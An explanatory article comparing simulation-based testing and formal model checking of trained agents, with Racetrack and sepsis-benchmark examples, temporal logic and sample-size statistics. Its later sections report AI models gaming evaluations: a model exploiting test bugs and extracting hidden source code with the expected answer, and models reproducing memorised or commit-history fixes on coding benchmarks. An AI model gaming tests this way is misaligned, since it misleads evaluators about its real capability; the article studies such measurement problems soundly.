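# Verifying a trained agent by simulation, and how it differs from formal model checking

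## What is checked, and the two ways of checking it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it, such as a program that plays games, steers a robot or recommends drug doses. Engineers often train agents instead of writing out their rules. The most common method is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to favour the actions that earned more. The result is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell simply by reading its many numerical weights what the agent will do in a situation it has not met. Anyone who wants to rely on the agent therefore has to check it, and there are two main ways to do so. Simulation runs the agent many times in an artificial environment and measures how often it succeeds. Model checking builds a mathematical description of the agent in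 its environment and examines every behaviour the description allows.

Researchers use Racetrack, a driving game on a grid, as a benchmark for planning and reinforcement learning. It is small enough to show what there is to check. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out the rules. The car starts at rest on a random cell of the start line. At each step, the agent chooses whether to speed up, slow down or hold its velocity in the horizontal and vertical directions separately, and the car moves in a straight line to a new cell. The car crashes if the new cell is a wall or is off the map, or if the line to it cuts through a wall. The agent wins if the car stops on the goal line or drives through it.

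Suppose someone has trained a network to play this game. An assessor can ask whether and how often the car reaches the goal line, and whether it hits a wall in any possible run from any starting cell. Both questions matter, because a car that never leaves the start line never crashes but also never reaches the goal. The success rate also doesn't explain the failures. If the car finishes 990 races in 1,000, the other ten may have ended in a wall, or the car may have gone round in circles until the step limit ran out.

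Either way, the assessor has to look at whole drives, because accelerating down a straight is harmless in itself but can make a crash unavoidable three steps later. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) points out that most work on verifying neural networks deals with single calls, such as labelling one image. That work therefore leaves out the sequence of decisions. Checking an agent means analysing the agent and its environment together over time, as a closed loop.

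### Verification and validation

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of AI safety research priorities from an international conference, defines verification and validation, the two terms that people in this field most often confuse. Both depend on a specification, a definition of how the system should behave. Verification provides justifications or guarantees that the system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). Validation ensures that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society ("did I build the right system?"). For the racing car, verification compares the network's driving with the requirement "reach the goal line and hit nothing", while validation checks whether that requirement covers what the owner wanted.

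A system can obey its rules exactly and still fail the people it serves. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart-home program that reasoned by the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence may not be the means to a good one. The designers gave having the lights on a value of −1, because lights consume resources, and gave people being safe a value of +10. They then posed a fire after dark, when people needed the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on counted as a bad consequence that was the means to people being safe, so the program ruled out the evacuation.

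The program had applied its principle correctly, but the designers said they had not fully grasped what the principle implied. Checking the program against the principle would never have exposed the fault. Dennis and Fisher also tried checking it against "always evacuate when there is a fire", which would expose it. But somebody has to think of that second requirement, because no verification method, sampled or exhaustive, will supply it.

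Fields use "verification" and "validation" differently. In *The ETKidney simulator* (2025), which describes a program for trying out rules for allocating donor kidneys, "verification" means checking that the simulator's code is correct, and "validation" means checking that the simulator is accurate enough for its purpose. Both terms there refer to checks on the simulator, and no trained agent is involved. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses "safety validation" for searching for violations of a specification and estimating how probable they are, which is verification by the Singapore definitions. *Formal* verification is a narrower term. The glossary of *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reserves it for mathematical techniques that prove or disprove properties of a system "or its formal model", a distinction that matters a lot for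 trained agents.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. In a trained agent, the policy is usually a neural network. A run is one execution of the agent in its environment, from a start state until the run ends or reaches a step limit.

The usual mathematical model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. A state must include everything that affects what happens next. In Racetrack, the state is the car's position and velocity, because a car at rest and a car at full speed on the same cell have different futures. Each state has nine actions, made up of three choices in each of two directions.

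An MDP defines which actions are available in each state, and a policy chooses among them. Gross (2026) illustrates this in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* with a four-state toy example about treating sepsis, a runaway response of the body to an infection. The doctor first chooses between two treatments. With treatment A, the patient survives with probability 0.3 and otherwise moves to an intermediate state. With treatment B, the patient reaches the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and otherwise dies. Only one treatment is available in the intermediate state, and the patient survives it with probability 0.8.

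The probability of survival has no single value until a policy settles the choice between A and B. If the policy always gives A, everything to do with B can be removed, which leaves a Markov chain, a model with chance but no choices. Its survival probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. The policy that always gives B produces a different chain, with a survival probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If a policy picks actions at random with fixed probabilities, those probabilities also become part of the chain.

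Gross then analyses a larger model that works the same way. ICU-Sepsis is a research benchmark built from the records of about 17,000 patients, with 717 states and 25 treatments (five dose levels of intravenous fluid combined with five of drugs that raise blood pressure). The MDP has 112,821 transitions, of which 35,045 remain once a trained policy has fixed the treatment in every state. The benchmark's makers warn against drawing medical conclusions from it, and the figures below describe the benchmark, not patients.

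### What "can reach its goal" means

People mean different things when they say that an agent "can" do something, and each meaning corresponds to a separate number on the sepsis benchmark.

Over all possible treatment policies, the highest achievable probability of survival is 0.8751. This maximum is a property of the environment and does not depend on any trained agent. The same computation gives the minimum, 0.633. Every policy's survival probability lies within this range, so a policy that scores 0.7 is closer to the worst possible result than to the best.

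An agent's goal probability is the probability that a run of that agent meets its objective. For the network that Gross trained, it is 0.8751, which matches the highest probability any policy can achieve. Gross first trained the network to imitate the optimal policy that the model checker had computed, and in later training a filter replaced every suboptimal choice with an optimal one. The match therefore shows that a network can represent the optimal policy, but not that ordinary reinforcement learning would have found it.

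*This policy always reaches the goal* means that every run the model allows ends there. No policy has this property on the sepsis benchmark, since even the best one leaves a 12.49% probability of death. In Racetrack, as described above, only the starting cell is random if the policy itself does not randomise, so "always" means from every cell of the start line. An agent might well achieve this.

A single successful run shows only that this policy's probability of reaching the goal is above zero, and hence that some policy can reach it. A video of a robot opening a door is evidence of this kind.

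These readings don't rule out harm along the way. Gross also labelled the states in which a standard organ failure score is in its top quarter, which count here as severe organ failure. The highest probability, over all policies, of surviving without ever entering one of these states is 0.4667. The trained policy cannot exceed that figure, but 0.8751 of patients survive under it, so at least 0.4084 of all patients survive after going through severe organ failure. A policy can be optimal for survival and unremarkable for survival without severe organ failure.

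Some of the harm is also outside the policy's control. Every policy has at least a 0.4428 probability of entering a state of severe organ failure, so requiring that an agent never enter one would fail every possible agent. Results also cover only the harms included in the model. The Racetrack map has no pedestrians, so a proof that the car hits nothing does not show that it would avoid them.

A safety property requires only that some bad event never happens, or happens with at most a stated probability, so a car that stays parked can satisfy it. A reach-avoid objective, a common way to combine safety with progress, requires the agent to reach a goal state without first entering a forbidden one.

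### Three things called a model

The word "model" can cause confusion here because it has three meanings. In machine learning, it means the trained network, as in "language model". In simulation, it means the simulator, the program that imitates the environment. In model checking, it means the formal description that the checker examines, such as an MDP or a Markov chain. The terms "network", "simulator" and "formal model" avoid this ambiguity.

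One object can fill two of these three roles. COOL-MC, the tool used in the sepsis study, takes an MDP written for a model checker and also uses it as the simulator in which the agent trains (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, *COOL-MC*, 2022). The network is therefore trained and checked on the same MDP. This prevents mismatches between the formal model and the simulator, but both could still differ from the real world.

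### Sampling runs, or covering a model

In simulation, the actual agent runs in an artificial environment and testers observe a sample of its runs. Model checking covers all the behaviours in a description of the agent. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of robotics engineers, presents both as fallbacks for systems too complex to verify directly by proof. One can abstract the system into a model that keeps the characteristics relevant to the requirements and verify that model, or run many synthetic tests against a simulation.

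One crash in simulation shows that the agent can crash, at least in that simulator, but a hundred runs without a crash don't show that it can't. If the true probability of crashing were 1 in 1,000, about 90% of such hundred-run samples would contain no crash. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) says that exhaustive verification can prove the absence of bad behaviours, and that testing or simulation never can. This is right for any system with too many possible runs to try them all, but the proof applies only to the description of the system. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) notes that simulation tests may reveal conditions that overturn a proof's assumptions, and that the simulator also needs checking against physical tests.

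It would be convenient if simulation dealt with goals and model checking with dangers. They don't divide up that way. The survival probabilities above are goal probabilities, and a model checker computed them. Going the other way, *ROVER* (2025) describes a policy trained to drive in the video game *Mario Kart*, which its developers ran 100 times and checked against a set of safety rules. That is a simulation testing safety properties. (The track and conditions stayed fixed, so the runs differed only through the policy's own randomness, and the sample has little to say about any other track.)

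A model checker can also use the trained agent itself rather than a stand-in. COOL-MC queries the network for its action in each state it reaches and builds the Markov chain from those actions. The method in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) can in principle handle a network of any size, but the policy must be memoryless, acting on the current state alone, and states and actions must be discrete. In such cases, as in simulation, the agent is real and only its environment is modeled, so the remaining difference is how much of the possible behavior each method covers.

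Labels in the literature do not reliably reflect this difference. Mazouni and colleagues classify statistical model checking as formal verification, and one of their examples is a method that lets a trained network drive on a simplified Racetrack. But statistical model checking uses sampled runs to estimate the probability that a formal property holds, so its result has sampling error, like any other simulation result.

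## Writing the objective as a condition that can be checked

Sampled runs and exhaustive computation both start with a condition that every run either passes or fails. "Drive well" is not such a condition, because two people can watch the same drive and disagree. "Reach the goal line without hitting a wall" is closer, but it doesn't specify what counts as hitting a wall or how long the car may take.

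The assessor first names the events that matter and attaches them to states. In the formal version of Racetrack, each state carries two true-or-false labels, *crashed* and *goal*, alongside the car's position and velocity. The code that sets these labels can be wrong. A fast car covers several cells in one step, so the program must work out which cells lie on its path. The original Racetrack models checked as many points on that path as the car had moved cells horizontally. For a car moving one cell across and five cells up, they checked only the landing cell, so the car could pass through a wall without being labelled *crashed*. A later version uses the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances, so it checks five points in this case. Simulation and model checking both take the labels as given, so neither would have exposed the mistake.

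### Eventually, always, until

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for the order of events in a run. Three of these operators are enough to express most objectives. The sign ¬ means "not".

| Formula | Operator | Reading for the racing car |
|---|---|---|
| F goal | eventually | At some step, the car reaches the goal. |
| G ¬crashed | always | At no step has the car crashed. |
| ¬crashed U goal | until | At some step the car reaches the goal, and it has not crashed at any step before that. |
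| F≤100 goal | eventually, with a limit | The car reaches the goal within 100 steps. |

Some authors write a diamond for F and a box for G.

*Until*, written U, is stricter than the everyday word because it requires the second condition to happen. A run satisfies "a U b" if b holds at some step and a holds at every step before it. A parked car fails "¬crashed U goal" because it never reaches the goal. Weak until, written W, doesn't require b to happen, so the parked car passes, and an assessor who uses W instead of U could certify an agent that does nothing.

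The reach-avoid objective for Racetrack is "¬crashed U goal". A crash ends the game, so exactly the same runs satisfy the simpler "F goal". The two kinds of formula are not equivalent in the sepsis benchmark, where a patient who survives after severe organ failure satisfies "F survived" but not "¬failure U survived".

### Adding a probability

In a version of Racetrack common in verification research, the road is slippery. Each attempt to change velocity fails with a fixed probability, often 20%, and the car carries on at its old velocity. Even a good driver may then crash sometimes, and the useful requirement is a bound on how often. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts such a bound around a condition on runs:

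P≥0.95 [ ¬crashed U goal ]

This formula is true of a state if a run starting there has a probability of at least 0.95 of reaching the goal without crashing first. If P=? replaces the bound, the result is the probability itself, which is the agent's goal probability.

Whether a requirement holds depends on which policies are checked. In the toy sepsis example, P≥0.8 [ F survived ] is true for the policy that always gives treatment A (0.86) and false for the one that always gives B (0.32). If the assessor gives the checker the MDP without fixing a policy, the standard reading requires every policy to meet the bound, so the result is false even though the policy that always gives A meets it.

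Reaching the goal with probability 1 is also a slightly weaker condition than reaching it in every run. On the slippery track, a car at rest could fail every time it tries to accelerate and never leave the start line. Each attempt fails with probability 0.2, so ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.2 to the power of 10, about one in ten million, and an endless string of failures has probability zero. An agent can therefore reach the goal with probability 1 even though this run is possible.

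### What a finite run can settle

"Never crashes" is a safety property. A run that violates it does so at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation, so a tester who sees the car hit a wall at step 12 can stop the run and record a failure.

"Eventually reaches the goal" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good happens at some point. No finite stretch of driving refutes it while the game continues, because the car might still arrive on the next lap, but an arrival confirms it immediately. "Never crashes" can't be confirmed until the run ends, even if the car hasn't crashed so far. The reach-avoid objective combines both kinds of requirement, so a crash refutes it, an arrival confirms it, and it remains undecided while the car is still driving.

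With a time limit, every run either meets the objective or fails it. A run that hasn't reached the goal by step 100 has definitively failed "reaches the goal within 100 steps", which makes this a safety property in the technical sense. Every simulation needs a limit anyway, because it has to stop. Racetrack testers have used 10,000 steps. If they count unfinished runs as failures, they measure the probability of reaching the goal within the limit, which is at most the probability of ever reaching it. A slow, careful driver will fail under a tight limit, so the requirement should state the number of steps instead of leaving it to the simulator's default setting.

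Knowledge of the model can sometimes replace the limit. Suppose the road is dry and the network always picks the same action in the same state. If the car returns to a cell at the velocity it had there before, it will repeat the loop forever, and the assessor can conclude that it never arrives. Someone who watches the car without knowing how the road or the network works can't conclude this.

A single crash refutes the condition "never crashes", but not "crashes with probability at most 0.01", which allows occasional crashes. Checking the probability bound requires many runs or an exact computation.

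### Why the training reward will not do

A reinforcement-learning agent's numerical target can be a poor measure for judging the agent, because its values may have been chosen to help training. In Racetrack, researchers who trained networks for verification gave a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and between −50 and −20 for a crash. They applied a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay. They chose these numbers because the agents learned well with them. With a harsher crash penalty, the agents learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with a milder one they tended to crash quickly.

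A rough calculation shows why the car stands still. It ignores the discount and assumes that the car gets no reward for merely driving or being parked. If driving off reaches the goal, for a reward of 100, with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash with penalty c, its average reward is 100p − c(1 − p). The reward for parking is 0. Driving is better only if p exceeds c/(100 + c), which is about 17% for a penalty of 20, 33% for 50, and 80% for 400. Early in training an agent crashes most of the time, so under a harsh penalty the best behaviour it has found so far is to stay parked.

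The reward can also rank two working agents in the wrong order. For example, a careful agent might reach the goal in 90% of runs and a hasty one in 80%. Both crash in their remaining runs, with a penalty of 20 for each crash. The careful agent's runs all last 60 steps, and the hasty agent's all last 10.

- The careful agent's average return is (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20) × 0.99^60, or about 48.
- The hasty agent's average return is (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20) × 0.99^10, or about 69.

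The hasty agent has the higher return but the lower goal probability. The discount rewards reaching the goal sooner, whereas "¬crashed U goal" ignores how long the agent takes. A related effect has been measured in real networks on Racetrack, where goal probabilities dropped sharply in one part of a map while the training return was still rising.

The rewards still worked for training the network, but the assessor needs a separate condition based on what the owner wants.

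### When the success condition is a test program

The Racetrack labels take a few lines of code. Agents built on language models, which are networks trained on text, can write programs and operate software, but they usually receive their objective in ordinary words. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) observes that such goals are often incompletely specified. He lists "When is a goal satisfied?" among the questions that are not central to existing programming concepts, and his working definition of an agent deliberately leaves the meaning of satisfaction open.

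Benchmark builders use a program that inspects the agent's output and returns pass or fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for trusting the result. *Task validity* means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the test returns a pass if and only if the agent succeeded at the task. One benchmark violated task validity by counting an agent that returned nothing as successful, although the agent could neither look up information nor interpret ticket rules.

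SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, shows how hard outcome validity is to achieve. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the old code and writes a fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken. The agent succeeds only if every test passes. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

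Even these 500 problems contained many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. In one case, the description covered a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests also checked two other repairs that the original programmers had made at the same time.

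The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The auditors did not re-examine the 362 problems outside that group. Because they started from the model's failures, they were likely to find tests that reject good work but unlikely to find tests that accept bad work.

Passes were also suspect, because there was evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the official fix or exact wording from the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests checked for a parameter that the description did not require. The model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced the parameter, so its pass relied partly on memory.

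OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review led by software agents identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. The faults again included overly strict tests and descriptions that left out requirements, but this time the reviewers also found misleading descriptions and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

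If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total. Some of these passes may be due to thin tests or lucky guesses. Models may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether strict tests lowered it more than thin tests raised it.

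### One set of runs, three scores

An agent can also exploit the test on purpose, and the assessor then has to decide how to count that run. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this decision in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

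| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model and its runs are the same. The confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty. The interval of 5 to 40 hours accounts for sampling error under one scoring rule, and the 71-hour estimate falls outside it.

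In temporal logic, counting cheats as successes corresponds to "F passed", and counting them as failures corresponds to the reach-avoid objective "¬cheated U passed". Leaving them out gives the conditional probability of passing given that the agent did not cheat. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 30 pass without cheating, 30 fail without cheating and 40 pass by cheating. The success rate is then 70% under the first rule, 30% under the second, and 30 out of 60, or 50%, under the third.

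METR's standard rule is right for measuring how often the agent does the job as instructed. It may understate what the agent is capable of, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. All three figures also depend on how many cheats the assessors detected, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It based its judgement that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

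Some objectives have no test program for an agent to cheat. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's next round of evaluations. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. A person's verdict is a legitimate pass condition, but readers need to know who judged, what question they answered, and how often two judges agreed.

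### Checking the condition before using it

An assessor can find many of these faults with little effort, for example by reading passing runs by hand. People naturally investigate failures, so they can easily miss a run that passed for the wrong reason. If one pass in ten is bogus, a random sample of 30 passes has about a 96% chance of including at least one bogus pass, though the assessor still has to recognise it.

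*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published scientific results. An auditing program, which the researchers compared with human judgement, reads each run for attempts to game the score. The agent has no access to the final test data, and a program separate from the agent's code computes the score. An earlier pilot on the original code repositories exposed shortcuts, which the researchers then closed off.

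The condition itself also needs testing, and the assessor can do this with deliberately bad agents. For Racetrack, these can include a parked car, one that circles, one that drives at random and one that heads straight for the nearest wall. The parked car passes "G ¬crashed", so the formula is too weak to stand for success. For a coding benchmark, the bad agents can include one that submits nothing, one that edits the tests and one that returns memorised answers. Correct solutions written in an unusual way test whether the condition is too strict. Running a few of these on the "get_annotation" problem would have exposed that fault, because the tests would have rejected them.

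The written requirement must also specify what the formula leaves out, including how the bound applies to the start states. Suppose an agent reaches the goal with probability 0.99 from each of nine cells on the start line and 0.40 from the tenth. Its average is 0.931, so it meets a bound of 0.9 if the start cell is chosen uniformly at random, but fails if the bound must hold from every cell. The assessor also has to decide what happens when a network picks an action that the environment doesn't allow. The assessor could reasonably count the run as a failure or substitute the network's next-best permitted action, but these choices can give different results.

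A complete requirement for the racing car could be that, starting at rest from every cell of the start line on this map, with a 20% chance that a change of velocity fails, the agent satisfies P≥0.95 [ ¬crashed U≤100 goal ]. A requirement for a coding agent would specify the initial state of the code, the time allowed, the tests that must pass, and what the agent may not do, such as changing the tests or looking up the official fix.

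## Running the simulations and deciding how many are enough

A requirement such as P≥0.95 [ ¬crashed U≤100 goal ] is about a probability, which a tester can't observe directly but can estimate by counting how many runs pass. Simulation-based verification uses that count to estimate the agent's goal probability, with a stated margin of error. The statistics are mostly old and much the same as for an opinion poll. Mistakes tend to come from how the tester chose the runs or when they stopped.

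### The procedure

For the racing car, the work goes in this order:

1. Fix everything that varies between runs, with its probabilities. The car starts on a random cell of the start line, each cell being equally likely, and each change of velocity fails with probability 0.2.
2. Freeze the policy. The network stops learning, and the tester switches off any random exploration that only served training.
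3. Run the agent. Every run gets a new start cell and new random numbers, and lasts until the car arrives, crashes or reaches the step limit.
4. Score each run as 1 if it meets the objective and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Divide the number of successes by the number of runs. The result, written p̂, is the estimate of the goal probability p.
6. Attach an error bound, which depends on the number of runs.

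Step 1 determines what the final number means. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes building a probability model of the situations a system will meet and drawing test cases from it at random. Testers often already have cases collected in another way, which they can still use by sorting them into classes and weighting each class's failure rate by the class's modelled probability. Suppose 9 of 900 test drives on dry roads failed, and 20 of 100 on ice. The raw failure rate is 2.9%. If ice makes up 30% of real driving, the weighted rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%. Most of that figure comes from the 100 icy drives, so its margin of error is much wider than a total of 1,000 runs would suggest.

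The whole procedure is worth trying on an agent whose goal probability is already known. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a check of this kind. The researchers ran neural policies for 600 steps in 512 parallel copies of an environment, which usually gave over 2,000 runs per policy, and counted truncated runs as failures. They also extracted controllers from the networks that were small enough to verify exactly, and the sampled values for these controllers were close to the verified ones.

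### How many runs

Suppose the tester makes n independent runs and the fraction p̂ of them succeed. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that this fraction is off by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The tester chooses an acceptable probability of error, δ, and needs the right-hand side to be no larger than δ. Solving for n gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a 5% chance of error (δ = 0.05), the numerator is ln 40, or about 3.689, and the denominator is 0.0002. The quotient is about 18,444.4, so the tester needs 18,445 runs.

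| Margin ε | Chance of error δ | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1,844,440 |

Raising the confidence level adds relatively few runs, but making the margin of error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. The required number of runs doesn't depend on how many states the environment has. A tester needs the same 18,445 runs for a toy track as for a model with billions of states, although each run may take longer in the larger model.

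The 5% describes the procedure rather than any single result. If many testers each made 18,445 fresh runs of the same agent, at most about one in twenty would get an estimate that was off by one percentage point or more. No tester could tell from their own data whether their estimate was one of these.

The formula has to hold for every value of p, so it gives more runs than necessary. The exact binomial interval of Clopper and Pearson uses the observed number of successes instead. Its upper end is the goal probability at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many successes or fewer, and its lower end is the goal probability at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or more. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that 9,701 runs are then enough for ε = 0.01 in the worst case,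 when half the runs succeed. If 97% of those runs succeed, the interval extends only about a third of a percentage point on either side.

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which approximates the distribution of p̂ with a bell curve. It is unreliable for probabilities near 0 or 1, where a good agent's results lie. If all 50 runs succeed, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the agent never fails. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is. Among the 11 verification tools they checked, the default method for probabilities was sound in five of the eight that accept a fixed number of runs, but in only two of the ten that calculate the number of runs from a target precision.

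The sample-size rule in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* uses a similar approximation. For a required failure rate below 1 in 1,000, an expected true rate of half that, and a margin equal to the gap between them, the rule gives about 7,700 runs and allows at most three failures. But a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass this test about 5% of the time, twice the intended 2.5%.

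Average returns are harder to estimate than pass rates, because one rare run can account for most of the average. Budde and colleagues built a small example where a very large reward occurs about once in 1,000 runs. They took samples of 500 runs and computed the usual 95% confidence interval for the average reward. The interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because most samples missed the rare run. A pass-or-fail score can't go wrong in this way, since no run can score more than 1.

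### Stopping early

Runs take time, so testers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But it is unsound to recompute the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, even with the exact interval. The interval is narrower when nearly all the runs so far have succeeded, so a lucky streak can end the test when the estimate is too high.

Budde and colleagues describe a safe alternative in two stages. The tester first assigns part of the allowed error to a pilot sample, then calculates how many runs to do next, based on the value in the pilot's interval that requires the most runs. Suppose 970 of 1,000 pilot runs succeed and the tester assigns them one of the five percentage points of allowed error. The lower end of the pilot's interval is then about 0.953, and roughly 2,000 further runs are enough for a margin of 0.01, for a total of about 3,000 instead of 9,701.

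If the tester only wants to know whether p clears a threshold, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (1945) is often quicker still. For the requirement P≥0.95, the tester picks a narrow zone around the threshold, say 0.94 to 0.96, in which either verdict is acceptable. After each run, they divide the probability of the results so far if p were 0.96 by their probability if p were 0.94. This ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.96/0.94, or about 1.02, and each failure by 0.04/0.06, or about 0.67. The tester accepts the agent when the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19. If p lies outside the zone, the chance of a wrong verdict is then about 5% or less.

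An agent that never fails passes after 140 runs, and each failure cancels about 19 successes. On average, an agent with a goal probability of 0.99 needs roughly 175 runs to pass, and one with 0.5 fails after about 15. An agent at exactly 0.95 takes about 1,000 runs and is about equally likely to pass or fail. The test gives only a yes or a no, without a trustworthy estimate of p.

Another approach is to use a bound that holds at every point in the test simultaneously. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops one for a related quantity, the probability that the next session shows a kind of failure not yet observed. The bound uses the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, because if there are many of these, others probably remain unseen. To test it, the researchers drew up to 3,000 sessions at random from a collection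 of 4,961, and repeated this 1,000 times. They had already sorted the collection's failures into kinds, so they could calculate the true remaining probability at each step. They compared the bound with other methods, including the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of times the tester might look. With δ = 0.05, correcting for 3,000 looks roughly triples the number of runs that Hoeffding's formula requires.

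### When no run fails

If every run succeeds, the estimated failure rate is zero, but a finite number of runs can't show that the true rate is zero, so an upper bound is more useful. If each run fails with probability q, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. After n runs without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

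Showing that the failure probability is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million, or 35 days on a single processor at one second per run. One failure in those 3 million runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n for n runs, so the tester would need 4.7 million runs in total with no second failure. The plan has to allow for this extension before the first run, because deciding to continue after a failure and applying the new bound would give the agent two chances to pass. For failures this rare, testers usually steer the simulation towards dangerous situations instead of waiting for them.

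*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to public lists of harmful requests, which testers use to check that an AI model refuses them. One list, AdvBench, has 520 requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would still give no harmful answers on the list 59.4% of the time. Seven of the eight lists in the review are long enough to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, but none is long enough to support a claim that it is below 0.1%. These bounds also assume that the requests are independent random draws. In fact, somebody chose them, so the bounds are weak evidence about requests unlike those on the list.

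### Statistical model checking with a network in the loop

When the objective is a formal property and the simulator is a formal model, the procedure above is statistical model checking. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, note that it works very efficiently on Markov chains with a step limit, but that guarantees are much harder to obtain without that limit or when the model leaves choices open. On some models with only 12 states, an earlier algorithm for open choices would have needed to simulate for longer than the age of the universe. Their own algorithm often gives reasonably precise answers within minutes, but it learns a model of the environment as it runs, which takes far more memory than counting successes.

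This problem doesn't arise when judging one trained agent, because the agent makes the choices. The project page *Deep Statistical Model Checking* describes a method that uses this fact and treats the network as a black box. At each step, the tool passes the current state to the network, takes the action it returns, and draws the next state from the probabilities in the MDP. Each run is therefore a sample from the Markov chain that the network and the MDP form. The tool never builds that chain, so it needs no more memory for 100 million states than for 100. The size and design of the network affect only how long each call takes.

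If the network picks an action that the current state doesn't allow, the run moves to a "stalled" state and never reaches the goal. The method's developers chose this rule so that the result would reflect the quality of the network as it was.

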